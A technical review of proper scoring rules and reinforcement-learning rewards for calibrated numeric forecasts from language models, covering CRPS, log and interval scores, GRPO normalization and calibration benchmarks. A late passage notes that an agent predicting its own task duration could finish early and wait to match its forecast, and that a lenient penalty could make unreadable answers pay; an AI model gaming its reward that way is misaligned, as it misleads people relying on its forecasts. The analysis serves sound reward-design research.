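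The training method doesn't transfer directly to language models either. If a weather network's temperature sample is too high, a small change to its parameters lowers that sample slightly, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction of that change. A language model's sampled number, such as 449, stays the same until a different digit is sampled. Developers therefore have to compute the loss from the digit probabilities, as Yan and colleagues do, or use reinforcement learning.

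Weather also provides far more outcomes. Each step of an FGN forecast has 87 million values to compare with what happened, and the records go back more than 40 years. Neighbouring values are strongly correlated, so they contain much less information than the same number of independent values would, but averaging over them still removes much of the noise in a two-sample estimate. A question about next year's sales of a particular product has one outcome. Training on a few thousand such questions gives a much noisier signal, and forecasters can't check calibration by asking the same question every day, as they can for the temperature in one town.

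Fixed units also help. NeuralGCM divides the errors in each variable by its typical change over 24 hours, which is known from decades of records. The choice of weights still affects the forecasts. AIFS-CRPS gives little weight to the upper atmosphere in its loss, which Lang and colleagues think is why its forecasts there are worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. The questions put to a language model also vary in scale, and often there are no past values to guide the weighting.

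When a language model predicts several related quantities, it has the advantage of writing them in sequence, so each number can depend on the earlier ones, and cross-entropy scores their joint distribution. A reward that applies the CRPS to each number separately would not score how the numbers depend on each other. If users care about the total cost of a project, the developer should score the total as well as the individual items, as NeuralGCM's training does with large-scale patterns.

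## Rewarding sampled numbers in reinforcement learning

The simplest reward for a sampled number is its closeness to the outcome. This reward improves accuracy but also teaches the model to give the same answer every time. Preserving the spread of answers requires a reward that depends on several answers together and a training algorithm that doesn't distort that reward afterwards.

### Rewards for single answers

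Suppose a program takes 400 milliseconds in 60% of runs and 700 milliseconds in the other 40%, and nothing in the prompt shows which time a run will take. The table gives the average error of three models.

| Model's answers | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 in 60% of rollouts, 700 in 40% (true distribution) | 43,200 | 144 |
| Always 520, the mean | 21,600 | 144 |
| Always 400, the median | 36,000 | 120 |

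Under squared error, the best policy is to answer 520 every time, although the program never takes 520 milliseconds. Under absolute error, the best policy is to answer 400 every time. The model that samples from the true distribution does worse in both cases.

No other reward for single answers would prevent this collapse to one answer. If a model varies its answers, its expected reward is the average of their expected rewards, which can't exceed that of always giving the best one. The choice of distance only determines which answer is best. A reward for exact matches favours the most likely value, and in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) describe the same collapse in models that answer medical and general-knowledge questions. The collapse is harmless when the question determines the answer, because a perfect model would always give that answer anyway.

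### Better averages from narrower answers

In GenRe², Chen and colleagues start with a model trained with cross-entropy to write numbers, sample complete numbers from it, and reward each one with its negative squared error. They tried two algorithms, GRPO and ReMax. ReMax compares each reward with the reward for the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token.

The main test used small models on 100 tabular datasets. When 128 sampled answers were averaged into one prediction, the root mean squared error was 0.533 after cross-entropy training, 0.527 after GRPO and 0.515 after ReMax. The gain from ReMax looks larger when the prediction is the median of the samples (0.548 before and 0.519 after), but averaging the original model's samples instead gives more than half of that improvement without reinforcement learning.

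Chen and colleagues started from a pretrained model that predicts how programs perform. Training it with ReMax raised the rank correlation between predicted and true values from 0.935 to 0.967 for memory use and from 0.536 to 0.598 for the running time of GPU programs. Further cross-entropy training on the running times raised the root mean squared error from 1.1 to 16.4, while ReMax left it at 1.1. A squared-error reward penalizes rare answers of the wrong magnitude more than cross-entropy does. But neither the original model nor the one trained with ReMax predicted the size of the running times better than a constant guess.

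Training also clearly narrowed the models' output, cutting its average entropy by more than half. Chen and colleagues also drew several samples per question and kept the one closest to the truth. The trained models did better with a single sample, but the original models overtook them as the number of samples grew. The original models must therefore still have been producing correct values that the trained models had nearly stopped giving.

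Chen and colleagues cite as evidence for the method that the trained models' samples were closer to the true value on average. That measure is improper because a model minimizes it by always answering the median. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning tends to sharpen the distribution too much and harms its uncertainty estimates. A later version of the method, which they presented at a 2026 conference, adds more detailed feedback on the model's own answers but is still designed to improve accuracy.

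### Scoring a group of answers together

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, use the CRPS of the whole group instead. Their Distribution-Aware Reward treats 12 sampled answers to each question as draws from one predictive distribution. In their example, the true value is 5 and the three answers are 3, 4 and 8. The average distance to the true value is 2, and half the average distance between answers, counting each answer's zero distance to itself, is 1.11. The CRPS is the difference, 0.89.

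That score is for the whole group, but GRPO needs a reward for each answer. Arabi and colleagues point out that giving every answer the group's score doesn't work, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which turns identical rewards into zeros. They tried splitting 256 rollouts into four subgroups and comparing the subgroups' scores, but training with this signal did not reduce the error.

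Park and colleagues credit each answer with how much worse the CRPS would be without it. Removing the 3 leaves 4 and 8 and raises the CRPS from 0.89 to 1.00, so the 3 earns 0.11. Removing either 4 or 8 raises the CRPS to 1.25, so each earns 0.36. The table also gives the credits under the fair CRPS, which corrects the plain estimate's bias against spread.

| Answer | Squared-error reward | Credit, plain CRPS | Credit, fair CRPS |
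|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | 0.11 | −0.33 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.36 | −0.33 |
| 8 | −9 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

The answer 8 has the largest error, but it is the only one above the true value. It earns as much credit as the answer 4 under the plain estimate, and it is the only answer with positive credit under the fair one. An outlier does not always earn credit. If the answers had been 7, 8 and 12, removing the 12 would have improved the CRPS.

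Subtracting the average has a side effect here too. The full group's score is part of every credit, so it cancels, leaving only the scores of the groups with one answer missing. On average, the update therefore improves the CRPS of 11 answers, not 12. With the plain estimate, the term that rewards spread is 10/11 of its correct size. If the true distribution and the forecast are both bell curves, the forecast with the best expected score has a standard deviation 0.84 times the true one, and its 90% ranges contain the outcome 83% of the time. With four rollouts, the figures are 0.53 and 62%. With two, the spread term disappears and the model trains on absolute error alone. The fair CRPS removes this bias if there are at least three rollouts. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the plain estimate is biased.

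A simpler-looking design would reward each answer for being close to the outcome and far from the other answers. Take minus the distance to the outcome, plus half the average distance to the other answers. Averaged over the group, this is exactly minus the fair CRPS. But Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that subtracting the group's average changes what such a reward optimizes. An answer far from the others raises their rewards as well as its own, and so raises the average that GRPO subtracts. With K rollouts, the share of the spread bonus that survives is

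(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

This is 45% with 12 rollouts, a third with four, and zero with two. At 45%, the best bell curve has about a third of the true standard deviation, and its 90% ranges contain the outcome only 42% of the time.

Multiplying a symmetric bonus like this one by 2(K − 1)/(K − 2), which is 2.2 for 12 rollouts, fixes the problem. The result is the same, up to a constant factor, as leaving one answer out under the fair CRPS. Gao and colleagues also propose a general correction that credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward. This correction is K times the rule Park and colleagues use.

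Gao and colleagues tested the correction by training a model with 9 billion parameters to reproduce how a country's population answered survey questions. With two rollouts per question, GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49 by making the model repeat the majority answer, while the corrected version lowered it to 0.08. With eight rollouts, the error was 0.18 for GRPO and 0.08 for the corrected version. The survey answers were choices among a few options rather than quantities, but the algebra is the same.

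### Results on programs and molecules

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on five datasets. Two contain the running times of GPU programs and the peak memory use of Python programs. The other three contain properties of molecules: solubility in water (ESOL), the energy released on dissolving (FreeSolv) and affinity for fat (Lipophilicity). They compared their reward with supervised fine-tuning and with a squared-error reward.

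Distribution-Aware Reward gave the most accurate averages on every dataset. The rank correlation on running times was 0.66, compared with 0.61 for supervised training and 0.60 for the squared-error reward. On FreeSolv, the root mean squared error was 2.36, compared with 2.76 and 2.56, although a specialized model that uses the molecules' three-dimensional structure reached 1.48. The extra computation was 0.04% of a training step. Asking the model to reason before answering didn't help. On ESOL, reasoning raised the error from 0.73 to 1.01 and the number of tokens per answer from 7 to more than 2,500.

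The next table gives the CRPS, which Park and colleagues normalized within each dataset, and the standard deviation of the sampled answers in the original units.

| Dataset | CRPS: supervised | CRPS: squared error | CRPS: Distribution-Aware | Spread: supervised | Spread: squared error | Spread: Distribution-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time (ms) | 0.307 | 0.411 | 0.339 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
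| Memory (bytes) | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.070 | 2,070 | 0.002 | 303 |
| ESOL | 0.307 | 0.296 | 0.279 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.255 |
| FreeSolv | 0.460 | 0.478 | 0.420 | 0.317 | 0.179 | 0.311 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.505 | 0.561 | 0.498 | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.128 |

As theory predicts, the squared-error reward made the model's answers to the same question collapse to nearly a single value. On memory use, the answers differed by a few thousandths of a byte, while the average error was about 30,000 bytes. Distribution-Aware Reward avoided most of this collapse and had the best CRPS on four datasets.

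The main calibration result is the error in the coverage of 90% ranges, averaged over the five datasets. It was 0.03 for Distribution-Aware Reward, 0.15 for supervised training and 0.42 for the squared-error reward. But Park and colleagues computed these figures after rescaling the variance of each model's predictions. These results show that the model's spread was larger on harder questions and could be corrected afterwards, but not that its samples had the right spread before rescaling.

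The raw samples were far too narrow. If a model's spread is right, its average prediction is typically off by about the standard deviation of its samples. On the three molecule datasets, the error was three to eight times that. Distribution-Aware Reward also gave less spread than supervised training on every dataset except ESOL. For models trained on running times, Park and colleagues measured how often the true value fell between the lowest and highest answers to a question. Their reward raised this share from 37.7% to 53.6%, but with the right spread it would have been about 85%. The true value would then be like another draw from the model, so it would be the lowest or highest of the 13 numbers (itself and 12 answers) 2 times in 13.

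This narrowness explains why the method did worse on running times, where supervised training had the better CRPS (0.307 against 0.339). Park and colleagues attribute the gap to a few difficult programs with extreme running times, and report that their method does slightly better when they leave out the worst 2%. But someone who asks for a distribution instead of a single number often wants a warning about those programs, and nobody can remove them before knowing how long they take.

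Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on artificial data from a known distribution with two peaks. They could have tested directly whether the model's samples matched that distribution, but their main measures there were again root mean squared error and rank correlation.

### How much of the gain comes from distance

Park and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time to find out what made the difference. The first two columns are rank correlations (higher is better), and the others are root mean squared errors (lower is better).

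| Reward | Running time | Memory | FreeSolv | Lipophilicity | ESOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.60 | 0.92 | 2.561 | 0.822 | 0.878 |
| Squared error plus a bonus for variance | 0.59 | 0.93 | 2.388 | 0.807 | 0.881 |
| CRPS without leave-one-out credit | 0.62 | 0.94 | 2.374 | 0.781 | 0.875 |
| Log-likelihood with leave-one-out credit | 0.63 | 0.95 | 2.368 | 0.797 | 0.880 |
| Distribution-Aware Reward | 0.66 | 0.96 | 2.360 | 0.776 | 0.871 |

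When the log-likelihood replaced the CRPS, the method kept half of its advantage over squared error on running times, three quarters on memory and nearly all on FreeSolv. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from scoring the answers as a group rather than from using the CRPS in particular. On FreeSolv, even a crude bonus for variance achieved 86% of the improvement.

However, Park and colleagues don't explain how they computed the likelihood. It must come from the 12 answers themselves, because removing one of them wouldn't change the probability that the model's own tokens gave to the true value. Counting exact matches would usually give a probability of zero, so they probably fitted a smooth curve, such as a bell curve, to the answers. An answer near the true value would then raise the likelihood, so this version of the log score would count distance too. The comparison also covers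 only the accuracy of the averages, so it can't show which score gives better uncertainty estimates.

### Dividing rewards by their spread

The training algorithm can undo the effect of a proper score. The original version of GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which puts easy and hard questions, or milliseconds and dollars, on the same scale. But all answers in a group are scored against the same outcome, and rewards vary more for some outcomes than for others, so the division gives some outcomes more weight than their frequency justifies.

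Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this problem in models that state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and are rewarded with the log score. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. On artificial data, the gaps were 0.239 and 0.002, and the model trained with the division gave only the most extreme probabilities available. Accuracy was almost the same either way, so a developer who monitors only accuracy wouldn't notice the problem.

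To see how this happens, suppose the true probability is 70% and the model's reports cluster closely around 0.7. Under the log score, a small change in the report matters more when the answer is no, because ln(1 − p) is steeper than ln p at 0.7. The standard deviation of the rewards is 7/3 as large after a no as after a yes. Dividing by it makes training behave as if the probability of a yes were

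0.7 × 7 / (0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3) = 84%

Once the reports reach 84%, the same calculation gives 93%, and repeating it moves them closer to certainty. The Brier score gives the same numbers. In effect, the division gives each outcome equal influence on the reports, so they always move towards the more frequent outcome.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend this result to questions with several possible outcomes. In large groups, training pushes the model to give each outcome a probability proportional to its true probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs. This can sharpen a forecast, flatten it or shift it towards particular outcomes. When they trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to forecast news events, dividing by the standard deviation made the forecasts too sharp. It worsened both the Brier score and the log score,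 whichever of the two served as the reward, and again left accuracy about the same.

Distribution-Aware Reward has the same weakness because Park and colleagues keep the division. Suppose a quantity is 0 in 70% of cases and 100 in 30%, and a model gives 12 answers. Nine are 0 and three are 100, which is slightly too few 100s. The table compares how much more credit the correct answers earn than the wrong ones.

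| Outcome | Frequency | Difference in credit | After division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 30% | 14.0 | 2.3 |

Without the division, the average push towards 100 is 0.3 × 14.0 = 4.2, and the push towards 0 is 0.7 × 4.1 = 2.9. Training therefore raises the share of 100s, as it should. After the division, the pushes are 0.7 towards 100 and 1.6 towards 0. The push towards 0 is larger for any mixture of the two answers, so the model ends up always answering 0, as it would with a reward based on absolute error.

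The effect is milder for quantities with many possible values. If the truth and the forecast are bell curves and the group is large, the forecast standard deviation that maximizes the divided CRPS reward is about 0.64 times the true one, and the forecast's 90% ranges contain the outcome about 71% of the time. This could be one reason the samples in Park and colleagues' experiments were so narrow, but the researchers report no run without the division.

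The usual remedy is to subtract the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec recommend this for yes-or-no forecasts, Ye and colleagues adopt it, and *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses it to train a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model with the log score as the reward. Removing the division can also help when only accuracy matters. When Chen and colleagues' models wrote ordinary decimal digits, it lowered GRPO's root mean squared error from 0.563 to 0.548, close to ReMax's 0.546. The weak spread bonus that Gao and colleagues describe needs a separate correction.

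Without the division, the problem of units returns. Park and colleagues credit the division for letting them use the same settings for milliseconds, bytes and molecular properties. A developer who drops the division needs a scale fixed in advance, such as the standard deviation of the training values, which Chen and colleagues used on the tabular datasets.

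## Rewarding the ranges and distributions a model states

A developer can also reward the uncertainty a model states. The model reasons about the question and writes a range or a distribution, and a program grades it against the outcome with a proper score. This avoids the main difficulty with sampled numbers, because each answer contains a whole forecast. The best policy is to write the true distribution every time, so there is no harm in training making all the rollouts alike.

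The score also rewards consistency across rollouts. Suppose one rollout gives a 20% chance that a program overruns its budget, another gives 60%, and the program does overrun. Their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. If both rollouts had given 40%, each would have scored 0.36. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts, and the same holds at every threshold of the CRPS.

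### Formats and matching scores

Each format needs a score that fits it, and each leaves something ungraded.

| What the model writes | Matching score | What goes ungraded |
|---|---|---|
| A range with a confidence level | Interval score | The shape of the distribution inside the range |
| Several quantiles | Average pinball loss | The tails beyond the outermost quantiles |
| Probabilities for ordered bins | Ranked probability score, Brier score or log score | Differences within a bin |
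| A mean and standard deviation | CRPS or log score of a bell curve | Skew and second peaks |

For an 80% range, the interval score is a penalty equal to the range's width plus 10 for each unit by which the outcome falls outside it. If the outcome is 70, the range from 40 to 60 gets a penalty of 120, with 20 for its width and 100 for the miss. The range from 20 to 80 gets a penalty of 60, all for its width. If the outcome is 50, the penalties are 20 and 60. The range with the lowest average penalty leaves a 10% chance that the outcome falls below it and a 10% chance that it falls above.

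The confidence level also affects how heavily the reward penalizes overconfidence. If a model states a bell curve with the right centre but half the true standard deviation, its expected CRPS is 8% above the best possible, while the expected interval score of the matching 90% range is 52% above its best possible. A developer whose model mainly writes ranges that are too narrow therefore gets a much clearer signal from the interval score.

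Richer formats carry more information but are harder for models to write. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a test of forecasting under interventions, asks language models only for the median because requests for many quantiles led to formatting errors that persisted across retries. Five percentiles seem manageable, since *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) collected them from 24 models.

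### How well models state ranges

Without special training, models state ranges that are too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models had to give each answer as a power of ten. On average, their 99% ranges contained the correct answer about 65% of the time.

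Asking for more confidence hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, 59% when it asked for 95% and 64% when it asked for 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model uses only a random slice of its own distribution each time and takes the ends of its range from that slice. If the slice held 65% of the distribution, the three figures would be 59%, 62% and 64%. These are close to the observed figures, but other explanations could fit three numbers equally well.

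Larger and newer models do better. *QuantSightBench* has 1,000 questions about quantities in the news between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's silver supply deficit. Eleven models could search a collection of earlier articles before stating a 90% range. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the outcome 79.1% of the time, GPT-5.4's 75.3% and DeepSeek v3.2's 61.5%. Coverage fell as the quantities grew, with most models above 80% for outcomes between 1 and 10 and below 65% for outcomes above 100,000.

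GPT-5.4 also did worse when the prompt asked for a range without naming a confidence level. Its coverage fell from 75% to 68%, and its average interval score rose from 7.3 to 11.4 (lower is better). The score is computed on logarithms so that large quantities don't dominate. A range whose ends differ by a factor of two adds 0.69 to the score, while a true value that falls outside the range by a factor of two adds 13.9, so misses account for most of these scores.

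Models are better at judging whether an answer is right than at stating ranges. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found an average gap of 7 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence and its accuracy. On QuantSightBench, the same model's 90% ranges contained the true value 16 percentage points less often than they should have. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that good calibration on right-or-wrong answers doesn't carry over to ranges.

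Models can place their ranges too low, in addition to getting the width wrong. Lee and colleagues asked models to forecast simulated worlds, which they could replay 1,000 times from the same point to find the true distribution of outcomes. In a strategy game, the models' 90% ranges contained between 22% and 77% of the replayed outcomes. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the stated 75th percentile 56% of the time, compared with at most 25% for a calibrated forecast. In forecasts of historical measles outbreaks in the United States, outcomes exceeded the stated 75th percentile 82% of the time at 20 weeks ahead.

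No model in the strategy game beat a simple rule that added the changes seen in other games to the current value. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the models were given only a written report of one game and ran at their lowest reasoning settings. Still, widening every range by the same factor would not fix forecasts that miss mostly in one direction.

### Rewards for stated confidence

Most reward training has dealt with right-or-wrong answers. A reward for correctness alone encourages guessing, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence *q* after its answer and pay

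c − (q − c)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *p*, because the second term is a Brier score. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

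The log score would not work here. With an honest confidence, the expected reward would be

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right. A model could earn 0 by writing obvious nonsense and stating a confidence of zero, and this would beat every answer with less than about a 65% chance. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably scaled bounded score avoids the problem.

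They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs. Rewarding only correctness gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while RLCR gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.40 for the untrained model, 0.46 after training with the correctness reward and 0.21 after training with RLCR.

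Predicting events that haven't happened yet is closer to numeric forecasting, because even a perfect model would be unsure of them. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a betting site. On 1,265 later questions, combining seven of the trained model's forecasts for each question gave a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a much larger model. The market's prices were clearly better, at 0.151.

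Turtel and colleagues also had a problem with dividing rewards by their spread. When they did this, 39% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% when they didn't. Many of the forecasts in that 39% were exactly 0 or 1.

Later work extended the approach to harder settings. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions generated from news articles, and its forecasts matched those of a 120-billion-parameter model. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), the model searches the web before it states a probability, and the Brier score of that probability is the only measure of how well it searched.

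Puri and colleagues reward a model for listing several answers with a confidence for each, which is closer to a full distribution. For example, the model might give tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score of the confidences. If the answers were numbers and the truth was 449, 450 would score no better than 900.

### Rewards for stated numbers

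Numeric examples are much rarer. Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026), in *From Critic to Confidence*, get a confidence for numeric answers without asking the model to state one. They trained Qwen models to estimate the carbohydrates in a described meal and the prices of appliances. The reward for an error of ξ grams or dollars is proportional to

exp(−ξ² / 200)

so an error of 7.5 earns about 75% of the maximum and an error of 30 almost nothing. During training, a critic network predicts the reward that each answer will earn. Dhaliwal and colleagues keep the critic afterwards and use its prediction as a measure of confidence.

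The critic ranked answers by reliability better than the model's stated confidence or token probabilities did. But its predicted reward does not give a range, because a value of 75% could mean either that the estimate is certainly off by 7.5 grams or that it has a 75% chance of being exactly right and is otherwise far off. The reward also grades a single number, so it still trains the model to give one best guess. Supervised fine-tuning produced smaller errors than training with this reward, though its confidence estimates were poor.

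In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly compared a distance-sensitive reward with one that ignores distance. They asked GPT-OSS-20B how much faster a new GPU program would run than a reference program. The model reasoned briefly and then wrote a probability for each of eight ordered bins. One reward depended only on whether the model named the right bin. A second added the Brier score of the eight probabilities, and a third added their CRPS, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

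The table gives changes from the untrained model, which had a calibration error of 0.441 and a typical error, based on the most likely bin, of 0.643 times the reference speed. The last column is the share of the best available speedup that a search would find by measuring only the programs the model ranked highest. That share was 82.9% before training.

| Reward | Calibration error | Error of the likeliest bin | Speedup found (points) |
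|---|---|---|---|
| Right bin only | −0.031 | +0.118 | −1.3 |
| Right bin and CRPS | −0.025 | +0.100 | −1.1 |
| Right bin and Brier score | −0.106 | +0.130 | +2.1 |

The result surprised Khan and colleagues, who had expected the CRPS to rank programs better because it gives partial credit for nearby bins. The differences in speedup are small given that the untrained model's speedup varied by nearly 4 points between repeats. The calibration result is more reliable, but it is based on whether the most likely bin was exactly right, which suits the Brier score.

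The scaling of the two rewards may explain much of the gap. Suppose two neighbouring bins are equally likely. Stating 50% for each instead of 100% for one improves the expected Brier score by 0.25. It improves the expected CRPS by only 0.036, a seventh as much, because Khan and colleagues divide the CRPS by the number of boundaries between bins, which is seven. The reward for the right bin was the same size in both cases, so it outweighed the CRPS. Training with the CRPS gave almost the same results as training without any calibration reward, which fits this explanation. A fairer test would give the CRPS a larger weight.

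The calibration error remained 0.335 even with the Brier score, so this is weak evidence for either reward. QuantSightBench proposes its logarithmic interval score as a reward for reinforcement learning, but reports no training with it.

### One outcome is a noisy reward

A proper score favors the true distribution on average, but training sees one outcome at a time. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, and one forecast says 70% and another 60%. The 70% forecast's expected Brier score is better by only 0.01, while the difference on a single event has a standard deviation of 0.092. The expected difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent events. Larger errors can be detected with fewer outcomes. For a numeric forecast scored with the CRPS, about 30 are enough to tell a bell curve with half the true standard deviation from the correct one.

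In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to state the chance that an American football team would win, given the situation in the game. Rewarding each forecast according to who won made calibration worse and corrupted the model's reasoning. A plausible explanation is that training reinforces whatever reasoning, sound or not, led to the highest forecasts after a win and the lowest after a loss. All the plays in a game also share one result, so the noise averages out more slowly than it would if each play had an independent result.

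They replace the single game's result with the share of past games that teams won from a similar position. They also stop the reward from changing the reasoning, either by having the model answer directly or by training it only on the tokens of its final forecast. With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly matched the betting market's calibration.

Replacing the outcome with the true probability keeps the Brier score proper, because it only removes the part of the expected score that the forecaster can't change. In the example above, the better forecast then leads by 0.01 every time. But the model can only learn what the reference rate contains. In the football experiment, a simple table of win rates had the same Brier score as the trained model.

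*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) used school arithmetic problems to isolate the effect of noise. It treated an answer of 70 as a 70% chance of "yes" and drew a random yes or no with that probability, so solving the problem gave the true probability. In most cases, training on the random results was harmful, and training on the probability itself did about four standard deviations better.

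Single outcomes can still be useful despite these results, since Turtel and colleagues improved their model with them. They had at least 10,000 different questions and used each only once, because the model overfitted badly when it was trained on the same outcomes again. A developer with fewer questions has more reason to look for a better training target than single outcomes.

For numbers, the equivalent is to grade the stated distribution on its excess CRPS relative to a reference distribution. For program running times, a researcher can build the reference by measuring each program 50 times, but this isn't possible for one-time outcomes such as next year's sales. Lee and colleagues suggest training on simulated worlds instead, which can be replayed to produce the reference distribution. No one has yet shown that forecasting skill learned there transfers to real events.

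### Honesty and calibration

*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) distinguishes rewarding honesty from rewarding quality. A forecaster who says that a program takes between 400 and 450 milliseconds, when it usually takes 600, is honest if she believes it, but her ranges are badly calibrated because her beliefs are wrong.

The log score and the CRPS are both strictly proper, so under either one a model gets its best expected score by stating the distribution it believes. Switching from the log score to the CRPS only changes how heavily each kind of error is penalized.

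Scoring a human expert's forecast draws out a belief the expert already holds. In training, the score also changes the model, and the reward depends only on the report and the outcome. A model whose 90% ranges are usually half as wide as they should be can therefore improve its score by learning to double them all, without learning which questions are harder. This rule improves calibration on the training questions but may fail on others. Calibration can depend heavily on the questions. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, it was near-perfect on familiar questions, but the calibration error was 0.21 on unfamiliar ones.

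### How a forecasting tournament grades numbers

Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems compete to forecast events, uses the log score even for quantities. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a numeric forecast is a probability density over a fixed range of values, and its score is based on the logarithm of that density at the outcome. If the outcome falls above or below the range, the site scores the probability the forecaster gave to that side, as it would for a yes-or-no question.

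The Metaculus FAQ doesn't compare the log score with the CRPS, but the design suggests why the log score suits a tournament. The main tournament score is the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average of everyone else's on the same question. That difference doesn't depend on the units, which matters because one tournament may ask about a percentage, a price and a date. The log score also works for yes-or-no questions, so Metaculus can add up scores from both kinds of question.

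To prevent extreme scores, the site adds a small uniform density to every forecast and limits how narrow a forecast can be. Compared with a flat forecast, the worst possible numeric score is −230 and the best is +183. A very narrow forecast gets about −230 whether it misses by a little or by half the range, so forecasters who want credit for a near miss have to put some probability on the values around their best guess.

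### What breaks the incentive

The guarantee of honesty holds only if the forecaster wants the best expected score, and prizes can change what she wants. Suppose a contest has one yes-or-no question, and the score is the log of a forecaster's probability for the actual outcome minus the log of 0.5. The contest pays the square of a positive score and nothing for a negative one. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects 0.08 if she says so and 0.34 if she says 99.9%, because she gets nothing for a wrong answer either way. Metaculus divides its prize money in proportion to squared total scores, but over many questions, and describes the method as "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. A developer who trains ten models and keeps the one with the best score on a few dozen questions creates a similar contest, and may select a lucky, overconfident model.

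Clipping a reward also encourages the model to state ranges that are too narrow. Suppose an outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and the model has to state an 80% range. The range from 10 to 90 gets the best expected interval score. If the developer caps the penalty at 100 to keep training stable, the best range runs from about 28 to 72, which contains the outcome only 44% of the time. Metaculus instead adjusts the forecast before scoring it, which distorts the incentive much less. Scores that are already bounded, such as the Brier score, need no cap.

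The penalty for an unreadable answer can also act as a cap. If that penalty is 100 and the average penalty for an honest range is 150, the model does best by writing unreadable answers. Turtel and colleagues gave unreadable forecasts the worst possible Brier score in training. An unbounded score has no worst value, so the developer has to estimate how badly an honest answer can score. Dhaliwal and colleagues, who also tried a reward equal to minus the error, set the penalty at 500, close to the untrained model's largest errors.

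A model's influence over the outcome it predicts is harder to fix. An AI agent that predicts how long its own task will take can finish early and wait until the predicted time. Even an honest forecaster gets a better expected CRPS when the outcome is more predictable, so the agent has an incentive to make it more predictable. The log score fails in RLCR because of a version of the same problem, since the model chooses the answer whose correctness it then predicts.

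Rewarding a model's stated ranges may not change the answers it samples. Epstein and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's stated 90% ranges with ranges built from the probabilities of its answer tokens. The stated ranges contained the true answer 63% of the time, compared with 85% for the token-based ranges. The token-based ranges were wider and had a worse interval score at the 90% level (33.3 against 27.9), but a better one at 95% and 99%.

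## Checking whether the uncertainty improved

A new loss or reward can raise a model's accuracy while making its uncertainty estimates worse, so a developer has to test the two separately.

### Setting up the comparison

The models being compared should differ only in their loss or reward. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B on yes-or-no questions about news events, using a different proper score as the reward in each of five runs. All five runs used the same starting model, 7,076 training questions and 200 training steps. On 965 new questions, the model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score (0.1648, against 0.1653 for the model trained on the log score), and the model trained on the log score had the best log score (0.513, against 0.519). These margins are small compared with the improvement over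 the untrained model, whose Brier score was 0.186.

A developer should therefore report at least one local and one distance-sensitive score, and Du recommends always including the log score. If each model wins only on the score it was trained on, the choice depends on which errors matter to users. A model that also wins on the other model's training score has stronger evidence in its favor, as with Yan and colleagues' cross-entropy models, which also had the better CRPS. If a model gives only samples, the developer has to fit a smooth curve to them to compute the log score. Leutbecher (2016), in *Ensemble Verification II*, suggests a bell curve with the samples' mean and variance. This fails if all the samples are equal, so the developer needs to choose a rule for that case before seeing any results.

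Cross-entropy also needs its own learning rate and stopping point, tuned as carefully as the new method's. Training both methods for the same number of steps doesn't guarantee that they use the same amount of computing. In the experiment by Turtel and colleagues, the reward that led to the longest answers used about seven times as many tokens as the one that led to the shortest.

### Rank histograms

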